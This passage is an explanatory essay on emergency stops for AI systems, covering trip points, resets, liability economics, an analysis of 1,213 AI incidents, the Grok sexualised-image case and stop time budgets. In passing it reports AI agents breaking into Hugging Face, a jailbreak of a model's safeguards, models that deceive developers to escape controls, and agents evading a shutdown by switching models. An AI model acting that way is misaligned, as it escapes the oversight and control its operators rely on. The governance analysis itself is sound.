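# Emergency stop mechanisms in AI governance: when to intervene, and what acting late costs

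## What an emergency stop is

An emergency stop is a mechanism that halts or limits a running system to prevent harm or cut it short. Examples include the red button on a factory press and the rule that suspends trading on a stock exchange after a steep fall. Companies and legislators are now working out how to apply such stops to artificial intelligence, especially AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages, changing files or spending money, with little human attention to each step. The difficulty is mostly timing, because acting on early signs will sometimes halt a system that was doing nothing wrong, while waiting for proof may mean stopping it after the damage is done.

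### The parts of a stop

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and tells the bank to pay. A fraudster then emails a batch of forged invoices with new bank details, and the agent starts paying them.

A stop for this agent needs a *signal*, something to watch. A sensible one here would be the total paid in the past hour to bank accounts the company has never paid before. The stop also needs a *trip point*, the level of the signal at which it acts, such as £10,000. Once the total passes that level, a small program between the agent and the bank blocks every further payment. The agent is then in a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm. Invoices wait in a queue and no money leaves, but the agent can go on reading and sorting. Finally, the stop needs a *reset*, the decision and procedure by which a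 stopped system may run again. Here, the finance manager goes through the payments, rejects the forgeries, and restores the agent's access.

A *trigger* is the event or evidence that justifies a stop, and it need not be a number. If a supplier phones to ask where its money is, and it turns out to have gone to a stranger, the finance manager should cut the agent off even if the hourly total is tiny. Strictly, a *circuit breaker* is an emergency stop that acts automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set level. A person can respond to things nobody thought to measure, but is slower than an automatic stop and may be unwilling to act. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today in September 2026 that operators who bear no liability for leaving a stop unused may have no rational reason to use it, since shutting off a data centre also shuts off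 everything else running there.

The part that carries out the stop is safer outside the agent. If the £10,000 limit were only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent that had just been fooled by a forged invoice would also decide whether to stop. The safe state needs thought too, because an agent halted between sending a payment and recording it may send it again after the reset.

Besides a full halt, the Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* lists milder actions, such as slowing the flow of requests, offering a reduced service or switching to a backup. Its example is a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence drops below 85% or its error rate passes 2%.

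### The electrical breaker

The term "circuit breaker" comes from the switches in a household fuse box. Current heats the wire that carries it, and an overloaded wire can start a fire. A breaker opens the circuit before that happens. Unlike a fuse, which must be replaced once it blows, a breaker can be closed again with a lever. It has all the parts of an emergency stop, with the current as the signal, open contacts as the safe state, and the lever as the reset.

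A common household circuit breaker can trip in two ways. A strip of two bonded metals bends as the current warms it, until it releases a latch and the contacts spring apart. An electromagnet can release the same latch with no deliberate delay, but only when the current is very large.

The strip gives the breaker its *inverse-time* curve, a deliberate delay before tripping that shrinks as the current grows. Beausoliel and Meese (1981), in *Experimentally Determined Performance of Some Residential Circuit Breakers*, measured the delay at the US National Bureau of Standards. Their breakers were rated at 20 amperes, the current they should carry indefinitely. At room temperature and 27 amperes, about a third above the rating, the breakers took from under two minutes to about 23 minutes to trip. At 40 amperes they took between 15 and 37 seconds. One breaker tested at higher currents tripped after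 about 14 seconds at 50 amperes and about 6 seconds at 70.

Above some multiple of the breaker's rated current, the electromagnet takes over. The *Guide to Low Voltage Circuit-Breakers Standards* (2015), from the British electrical trade association BEAMA, gives its response time as under a tenth of a second. The electromagnet begins to respond at three to five times the rated current in the most sensitive standard household type, and at ten to twenty times in the least sensitive.

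The delay lets motors start. They draw a surge of current as they do, and a breaker that tripped on every surge would be useless in a house with a refrigerator. A slight overload also heats a wire slowly, so there is time for it to pass. Writing from the point of view of ABB, which makes breakers, Weinmann explains in *What you need to know about miniature circuit breaker trip curves* that a fast-acting breaker protects equipment very well but often trips unnecessarily, which is expensive, while a more tolerant one keeps the process running but lets the cables get hotter.

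The same design suits the invoice agent. Suppose it has a second limit of £15,000 in a week besides the limit of £10,000 in an hour, both counting only money sent to new accounts. A thief who takes £20,000 an hour trips the first limit in half an hour. One who takes £1,000 an hour trips the second after fifteen working hours, near the end of the second day. Payments of £100 an hour, about what a few honest new suppliers might cost, trip neither limit. With only an hourly limit, the company would either miss the slower thief or halt the agent whenever it took on a new supplier.

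Breakers also fail to trip. In the 1981 tests, one breaker carried 27 amperes for four and a half hours at 61°F (16°C) without tripping, though at 77°F (25°C) it had tripped in 16 minutes, so the trip point marked on the case is not quite accurate in a cold room. Beausoliel and Meese then made short circuits by driving nails through cables, and in 27 of 64 tests the breaker did not operate. The circuit opened only because the metal where nail met wire melted explosively. Cotton packed around the wiring caught fire in ten of the tests. The recordings suggest that the breakers failed to trip because contact between nail and wire was intermittent, so the current came in pulses of a few thousandths of a second, most of them too short for the breaker. These were old breakers from two manufacturers, tested under deliberately harsh conditions, so the failure rate is weak evidence about houses today.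 But other kinds of stop can fail in the same way, missing a danger large enough to do damage because it arrives in a form the stop's trigger does not detect.

A building has many circuit breakers in series, and engineers try to coordinate them so that the one nearest a fault trips first and the rest of the building keeps its power. This is called *selectivity*, and it is hard to achieve. Cooper Bussmann's *Circuit Breaker Curves* (2005) gives the example of a 4,000-ampere short circuit below a 90-ampere breaker, which is itself below a 400-ampere breaker. The smaller breaker unlatches first, but the larger one also unlatches before the smaller one's contacts have parted and the current has stopped. A breaker can't stop opening once it has unlatched, so both open, and everything else on the larger breaker loses power unnecessarily.

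One remedy is to make the upstream breaker wait. In another of the company's examples, a 100-ampere breaker delays for 6 cycles of the mains and an 800-ampere breaker for 24, which on American current is 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. But a fault that the small breaker fails to clear then burns for longer, doing more damage and putting anyone working nearby in more danger. Cooper Bussmann makes fuses, which compete with breakers, so it has an interest in stressing this drawback, but the physics is not in dispute.

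AI systems also have breakers in series. The limit on the invoice agent is the closest to the fault. Above it there may be a switch that stops all of the company's agents, and above that, the provider of the underlying model can cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. If all of these responded to the same warning sign at the same speed, one forged invoice could halt work at thousands of firms.

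### False, late and missed stops

Whether a stop was right depends on what would have happened without it, which gives four cases.

| | Serious harm was coming | No serious harm was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Something stopped the system** | A timely stop if it came before the harm; a *late stop* if it came after harm that an earlier one would have avoided | A *false stop* |
| **Nothing stopped the system** | A *missed stop* | Normal running |

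The upper left cell holds two outcomes because the result depends on when the stop acts. If the forged invoices total £60,000 and the stop acts after £15,000 has been lost, it is too late for that £15,000 but in time to save the other £45,000. Most real stops that do any good are probably mixed in this way. The later a stop acts, the less it can save and the closer it comes to a missed stop.

People can tell whether a stop was needed only afterwards, and sometimes not even then. The invoice agent is an easy case because the finance manager can find the forgeries in the queue. When the danger was that somebody might misuse a system, a successful stop prevents the misuse that would have distinguished it from a false one.

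The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false stop of the invoice agent means that some suppliers wait a day for their money, while a missed stop may mean a loss the company never recovers. In time-sensitive applications, though, the Alan Turing Institute warns that false alarms can do more harm than the faults they guard against. For example, a medical system might stop working in a busy emergency department. Over-sensitive settings produce false alarms, and settings that are too cautious about raising an alarm miss real failures. A slow decline can also cause serious damage without ever leaving the normal range, just as a thief can steal a large sum while staying under an hourly limit.

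### "Circuit breaker" and "kill switch"

People who write about AI use "circuit breaker" in several senses. In governance it means a rule, or a power that a rule gives someone, and it can be part of a contract. In the National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs advises businesses that buy AI systems to agree in advance which events allow an interruption, whether a party may then suspend the system or end the contract, who pays during the interruption, and what audits or tests must come before a restart. These terms are close to the parts of the invoice agent's stop, with money and liability added. The list also includes a person's right to intervene, which is only loosely a circuit breaker.

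Engineers use "circuit breaker" to mean an automatic limit on a running system, such as the cap on the invoice agent. Before AI agents were common, programmers already used the term for code that stops calling a failing service after a set number of errors and tries again after a pause. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues gave the same name to a training technique that interrupts harmful output inside the model as it forms, which is a separate subject.

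"Kill switch" is even vaguer. USA Today calls it a "catch-all phrase" for any guardrail that could keep an agent from doing something unwanted. Vermeer's examples range from pulling the plug in a single building, which he thinks could be trivially easy, to shutting down the internet, which the phrase might cover at global scale. In Congress, it means a government order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the government tell a company to turn a model off.

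Turning a model off may not stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that an agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the surrounding program that gives the model its memory and tools. If one model is shut off, the harness can call another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, since a harness is a few dozen lines of code that can run anywhere. This may be right for an agent that is copying itself from machine to machine, but it is much too pessimistic for the invoice agent, whose harness runs on a server the company owns and which cannot move the company's money without the bank's consent. What a stop has to shut off depends on how the agent could cause harm.

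### What a stop is not

A licence permits a system to start running, so the authority judges the system beforehand, usually from documents and without time pressure. An emergency stop halts a system that is already running and may have passed every earlier check. Withdrawing a licence is also an emergency stop if the holder has to shut down at once.

A recall takes back a defective product, as when a carmaker calls in vehicles with bad brakes. It can take months, and it ends when the maker has repaired or replaced the product. An emergency stop responds to an immediate danger, and it can come before anyone knows the cause. The two are hard to tell apart for an AI model that customers use over the internet, because the company can withdraw it from all of them at once. Neither a recall nor a central stop can do much about a model whose files people have already downloaded.

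A refused request is smaller in scope than either. An agent that declines to pay one odd invoice makes that judgement itself and carries on with the next invoice. A stop comes from outside the agent and blocks whatever it would have done next, including valid payments.

In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a limited way around a model's safeguards, was no reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. In July, AI agents belonging to its competitor OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue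 agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

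## Choosing between stopping before harm and stopping after it

Anthropic thought the government's order came too early, while OpenAI conceded that it had responded too late. Anyone who designs an emergency stop has to choose between these risks in advance by deciding how much must go wrong before it is triggered.

### Five points at which a stop can come

A *preventive* intervention acts on signs of danger before harm occurs, and a *reactive* one acts after harm has occurred or someone has demonstrated it. The table lists five points along the range from preventive to reactive, again using the invoice agent as the example. Most of the AI cases come from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University.

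| Point | The invoice agent | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testers fool the agent with forged invoices, so the company never connects it to the bank | OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Precursor | A batch of invoices arrives with changed bank details | The US order of June 2026, after someone demonstrated a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 |
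| Near miss | The agent orders a payment to a thief, and the bank happens to reject it | Developers must report to California a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but need not stop it |
| First harm | A supplier reports that its money has gone to a stranger | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts |
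| Harm above a set size | Confirmed losses pass £10,000 | X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, after millions of sexualised images and a public outcry |

The last case fits its row poorly because an outcry is not a threshold that anyone set. Laws also differ in how early they require a stop. In the EU, a company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it once the company has reason to consider it dangerous, while Vietnam requires suspension once a serious incident occurs.

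An emergency stop can be set to trigger when warning signs reach a threshold, even if no one has been harmed. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, a California bill that failed in 2026 would have silenced the companion chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

### How company thresholds hold back a release

The earliest AI stops are the *capability thresholds* that developers set for themselves. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which further safeguards are necessary. It expresses a capability threshold in terms of what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. A *red line* marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

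A capability threshold has the same parts as any other emergency stop. The signal is the model's performance in tests, such as whether it can help a novice build a biological weapon. In the safe state, the model stays inside the company, and the reset comes when the safeguards are ready. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the next level of safeguards in place and testing again to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger.

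In practice, the thresholds have mostly changed how companies release models, and seldom whether they release them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from spring 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added protection against theft and *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, set below the level that would require action, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues would rather have independent bodies set the thresholds, and they want companies' plans to include refusing to release a model.

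The promise to stop has also weakened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out three scenarios for what its competitors are doing, and Perez finds a commitment to delay "as needed" in only two of them. OpenAI's commitment was tested in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal activities that fell short of stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

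The stops in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are useful, but they cover only the early stages. Perez found nothing in the frameworks that provides for halting a model already running.

The company that sets the threshold usually also runs the test and loses money if the model fails it. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to their survey in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can distort the process and that existing tests of models are limited. They also wanted companies to disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but did not agree on what else companies should do.

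### The case for waiting

People have better evidence when they stop a system after it has caused harm, such as a forged invoice that an agent has paid. Stopping it earlier means acting on a prediction, for example that a model might help a criminal, and people who act on such predictions will stop many harmless systems.

Stopping an activity after harm can cause large losses. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, including on rigs whose operators had done nothing wrong. A federal court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Officials withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, drilling permits fell by about 71 per cent, and two drillers later went bankrupt. Perez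 cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs, though the spill must account for some of them.

Requiring harm before a stop also limits how officials can use the power. An official who must point to damage can be wrong about its cause, but one who only has to predict damage can stop almost anything, including the product of a company that has annoyed the government. In June 2026, the government cited the demonstrated bypass but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. The models were back in general use by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass. Without a disclosed finding, outsiders could not check whether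 this was a false stop, though the lack of one does not prove bad faith.

Stopping a system after harm is cheaper to administer than stopping it before. Shavell makes this argument about courts and inspectors in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. An inspector has to check everybody's conduct, while a court that applies a negligence rule examines only the conduct that ended in harm. If one system in a thousand goes wrong, the inspector has to check all thousand, while the court has only one to examine and can do so much more closely.

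All this assumes that people can tolerate the first harm. Reacting only after harm is a poor policy if the harm cannot be undone, if it grows faster than anyone can respond, or if whoever caused it cannot pay for it. Economists have analyzed this last problem in some detail.

### Shavell's four determinants

When a stop comes only after harm, somebody has to bear that harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of making people careful. Under liability, a firm that causes an accident pays the victims afterwards, so it has a reason to take care beforehand. Under safety regulation, an authority sets requirements that apply whether or not an accident ever happens. Neither is an emergency stop, but the comparison applies well because a policy of stopping only after harm relies on liability to deal with the harm done before the stop. Shavell identifies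 four factors that determine which approach works better.

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A firm usually understands its own activity better than an official does, including what each precaution would cost. If it expects to pay for accidents, it can choose sensible precautions itself, whereas a regulator with poor information will demand too much of some firms and too little of others. This favours liability after harm over rules before it, except where understanding the danger takes research that no single firm would do. AI is a mixed case. A model's developer can test it at length, but a company that rents the model to handle invoices knows a lot about its suppliers and very little about how the model will respond to an unusual email.

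The second is whether the injurer can pay. Suppose a start-up with £20 million in assets runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing £500 million of damage, and a safeguard costing £1 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is £5 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the start-up can't lose more than its £20 million, so its expected loss is £200,000 a year, and it will not buy the safeguard. In general, society faces an expected loss of *p* × *h*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *h* its size, while the firm faces *p* × min(*h*, *w*), where *w* is the firm's wealth. Once the harm exceeds the firm's wealth, the gap between these two losses grows with the size of the harm.

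The third determinant is whether the injurer may escape suit. Victims may not know that they have been harmed or by whom, each may have lost too little to bother suing, or the evidence may have gone by the time the harm appears. If victims of its system would succeed in only one case out of four, the start-up's expected loss drops again, to £50,000.

The fourth is administrative cost, which favours liability for the reason already given, that courts have work to do only when harm occurs.

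So knowledge and administrative cost usually favor liability, and the other two factors favor regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that it is generally better to use both. Regulators know too little to set the right level of care, and under liability alone, firms that cannot pay for the harm or may never be sued take too little care. It is probably better to combine both kinds of stop, too. A company can let the invoice agent run with a limit that stops it once losses reach a set amount, and still refuse beforehand to give it access to the payroll.

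### What a delay is worth

Shavell's framework largely omits learning. Someone who delays a decision may know more when they make it, which matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

Two papers published in 1974 made the point independently. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* treated irreversible investments more generally. An area left wild this year can still be developed next year, but development is hard or impossible to undo. If information about the area's value is on its way, a planner who compares only average outcomes will overrate development, because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to change course, which is called *option value*.

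Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy and run. Publishing would bring benefits worth £4 million in the first year. After that, there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is safe and brings another £20 million, and a 10 per cent chance that criminals find a use for it and cause £100 million of damage. The expected value of publishing now is 4 + (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100), or £12 million. Waiting a year and then publishing regardless is worth £8 million, because the company loses the first year's benefits. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the company could publish it only if it is safe, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20, or £18 million. In that case the company should wait, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

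Whether to wait depends on how good the tests are. Let *d* be the share of dangerous models that a year of testing would catch, and assume the tests never flag a safe model as dangerous. Waiting is better if *d* × *p* × *L* is more than *G*, where *p* is the chance of danger, *L* the damage and *G* the benefit given up during the wait. With perfect tests, *d* × *p* × *L* is £10 million and *G* is £4 million, so waiting is better. If the tests catch only 30 per cent of dangerous models, *d* × *p* × *L* falls to £3 million, and the company does better to publish now. A pause has option value only if people learn something during it, so the experts who doubted existing tests of models were doubting one of the main reasons for a pause.

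Irreversibility is often cited as a reason for caution, but it can also be a reason not to stop. Some of the drilling rigs that left the Gulf did not wait nearby for the courts to finish, and a bankrupt driller can't restart when the order is lifted. If a stop does permanent damage and the harm it guards against is small or repairable, letting the system run a little longer while someone investigates keeps more options open. If a stop can be lifted without much loss, stopping keeps more options open. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on after nineteen days, so the June suspension preserved the government's choices, whatever its other merits.

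Waiting is also less valuable if someone else can take the irreversible step. A developer that holds back its model while a rival publishes an equivalent one gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm.

### Wrong refunds and dangerous weights

Suppose an online shop's AI agent issues 400 refunds a day, averaging £30, and a clerk suspects that 5 per cent of them are wrong. The shop would be losing £600 a day. Handing all refunds back to staff would cost, say, £2,000 a day. The shop should keep the agent running for two days while the clerk checks a sample, because this risks losing £1,200, some of which customers will return, while a needless two-day stop would cost £4,000.

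Shavell's determinants lead to the same conclusion. The shop bears the loss itself, so nobody needs to sue it or worry about whether it can pay. It also has the records and can check them easily. If the agent wrongly *refuses* refunds, however, the customers bear the loss. Each loses perhaps £30 and hardly any will go to court, so the shop has much less reason to look for the error.

Even with wrongly issued refunds, waiting is safe only while the losses stay steady. If someone posts a trick for fooling the agent, and it issues five wrong refunds in the first six hours and twice as many in each six hours after that, the shop will have issued 1,275 of them after two days, worth more than £38,000. Most of the harm could still be reversed in principle, but tracing over a thousand strangers would be difficult. The shop can safely wait to react as long as it has a limit on total losses that takes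 effect without waiting for the clerk.

Once people have copied a model's released weights, the company cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The damage could far exceed the company's assets. Victims may find it hard to sue, because the immediate wrongdoer is an anonymous attacker who may act years after the release, and it would be difficult to prove that this particular model made the difference. It is less clear whether the developer or the government knows more about the risk. The developer knows its model best, but a government may know more about which missing knowledge is holding attackers back. Acting after harm usually has lower administrative costs, but so few companies can train a frontier model that checking each release beforehand is affordable.

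Shavell's analysis and Arrow and Fisher's both imply that the decision on a model's weights should come before release. Neither analysis settles which weights are dangerous, and researchers and defenders lose out whenever a company withholds a harmless model. A company can reduce that loss by offering the model as an online service first. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 to the public with filters and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, a less restricted version. The company could learn from real use and still withdraw both models, which it did three days after the public release.

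### What happened in 1,213 incidents

These arguments assume that somebody will react when harm appears. Perez checked this against the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, and found that usually nobody reacted.

The May 2026 edition of the database held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately apply it to the other 1,400. The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what if anything had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their classifications differed, Perez applied rules fixed before the full set was resolved but after reviewing the differences in a preview of 200 incidents. This left 1,213 incidents in which AI was central.

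Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, private organisations made 76, for example when a developer withdrew a product, and government agencies made 58. Courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 were automatic stops built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

Of the 972 cases with no stop, Perez found 340 in which somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

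| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The COMPAS software, which American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is typical of the first column. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and judges could have stopped using it, but no institution was responsible for withdrawing it. The second column includes a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Because a person had no time to decide anything, only a better automatic stop could have saved the driver, though a reactive stop could have protected later drivers. For systems that acted with little supervision, such as robots and self-driving cars, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

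The 80 per cent figure covers only reported incidents. The database tends to leave out successful prevention, because a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to make the news. It also leaves out most false stops, so it can't show whether acting earlier would have been worthwhile. Perez's rules are also strict, and don't count withdrawing a system after a completed harm as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident was still recorded as having no stop.

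The reasons are less certain than the total. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but on feasibility in only 60 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Perez's instructions classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although they also noted that screening such content reliably beforehand is not technically feasible. Giving more weight to this technical limit would move many cases from the left column to the right. The contrast between physical harm and the rest looks more robust, though it too comes from an analysis that Perez had not planned in advance.

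### What acting late cost in the Grok case

The best-documented late stop of 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress the people in photographs.

There were early signs of harm. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December the detection company Copyleaks counted about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching. The same day, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him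 in a bikini, and demand rose sharply.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. It estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including images of men and children. X limited image creation to some paying users on 8 January, and about a week later barred requests to put real people in revealing clothing.

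These totals imply an average of 200,000 to 270,000 sexualised images a day. If X had imposed the first restriction on 2 January, when the pattern was already visible in the data, it would have prevented roughly 1.2 to 1.6 million of them. The estimate is rough because the daily rate varied and the restriction did not end the abuse. A false stop would have done little harm by comparison, since users would only have been unable to edit pictures of people for a few days.

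The larger estimate also counts images more loosely. The Center treated swimwear as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center's researchers did not look at the prompts, so they could not separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones. Their figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 in a sample of 20,000, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). His statement does not contradict the estimate, which also includes sexualised images without nudity.

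X also had chances to act before any of this happened. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

A late stop could not recall images already published. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, Virginia's attorney general alleges that nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's study were still public on X at least a week after researchers identified them. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, as Conger and colleagues noted. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even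 when the user said that the subject had not consented.

Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is rich enough to settle large claims. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, but only part of that is for complaints about Grok, so the sum does not measure what the delay cost. Shavell's third determinant, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, matters more here than his second, the ability to pay, because a victim has to find the image, identify who is responsible and persuade a court. In one British case, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, the company argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach anyone's privacy and maintains that it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse.

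Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by American states on 23 November 2026, more than ten months after the images. The British regulator Ofcom, which opened its investigation in January, had still not announced a provisional finding in October, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

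## Working out how much time there is

X let Grok's image tool run for about a week after the abuse became obvious, which was plenty of time to decide. Some systems do their damage before anyone can find the person in charge. The designer of an emergency stop therefore has to estimate how much time there is to act and whether the stop can finish within it.

### The time budget

The *time available* runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until it is too late to avoid the harm. Four stages have to fit inside it. Someone, or some program, has to detect the trouble, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop, and then the effects already under way have to die down:

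detecting + deciding + acting + dying down < time available

Suppose the bank holds the invoice agent's payments until five o'clock, then sends them all, and the company cannot recover the money afterward. If forged invoices start to arrive at two, the company has three hours to stop the payments. A clerk checks payments to new accounts once an hour, so detection may take 60 minutes. The finance manager needs 30 minutes to call back and study the list, the IT desk needs 5 to cut off the agent, and the bank needs 25 to cancel the held payments. The total is 120 minutes, which leaves an hour to spare. If the forgeries start at half past three, the stop is half an hour too slow.

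The time budget has to use the slowest plausible time for each stage, even though the clerk might happen to look at five past two. The easiest stage to forget is the last one, after the agent has been cut off, because payments already at the bank are not stopped by then.

Engineers who design safety systems for factories and chemical plants use a similar quantity, the *process safety time*. *Process safety time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, uses the definition in the international standard IEC 61508. It is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives the example of a motor that speeds up out of control. When it passes a set speed, the safety system cuts the power, and the motor must stop before the process safety time is up.

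A failure can begin long before any instrument shows it. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures process safety time from the moment the process reaches the trip point, because it may be impossible to know when the original failure occurred. Suppose the pressure in a tank starts to rise, reaches the trip point after 14 minutes and would burst the tank after 20. The process safety time is 20 minutes by the standard's definition and 6 by Dearden's. A stop that takes 10 minutes would seem fast enough by the standard's definition, but if it started at the trip point it would finish 4 minutes too late. PTQ, a trade magazine for oil refiners, avoids this confusion in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) by giving the two periods separate names. A lower trip point would give the stop more time but cause more false stops.

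A common rule in industry is that a stop should take less than half of the process safety time. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* bases the rule on uncertainty about how much time there is. Dearden treats the margin as an allowance for wear, because a stop gets slower as valves stick and sensors clog. A stop that uses half the time when new can take twice as long before it is too slow, which allows for growth of about 7 per cent a year for ten years. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, because it doesn't depend on the equipment or its service life. For electrical parts that hardly wear, Dearden suggests allowing 0.5 per cent a year, so a stop could use about 95 per cent of the time, less an allowance for an inaccurate trip setting.

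Half is probably still a sensible starting point for an AI system, even though software does not clog. Staff who have had many false alarms respond more slowly to the next one. The company may also replace its model with one that works twice as fast, which halves the time available even if the stop mechanism stays the same.

The same budget can be used to work out how often someone must check. If the limit is half the available time, the invoice company has 90 of its 180 minutes. Calling back, cutting off the agent and cancelling payments take 60 minutes, which leaves 30 for detection, so the clerk has to look at least every half hour. In a podcast, the safety consultancy Kenexis describes a standards group adding a target of this kind, the *maximum equipment response time*, because process safety time only partly helps in deciding how fast the equipment must be.

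### How fast the harm grows

The bank's five o'clock deadline makes the time available easy to define. More often, harm builds up, and the effect of stopping late depends on how it builds. The table compares three kinds of harm. Steady harm and doubling harm both start at one unit, but every ten minutes steady harm grows by one unit while doubling harm doubles. Sudden harm arrives all at once at minute 45.

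| Stop at minute | Steady harm | Doubling harm | Sudden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | 64 |
| 90 | 10 | 512 | 64 |

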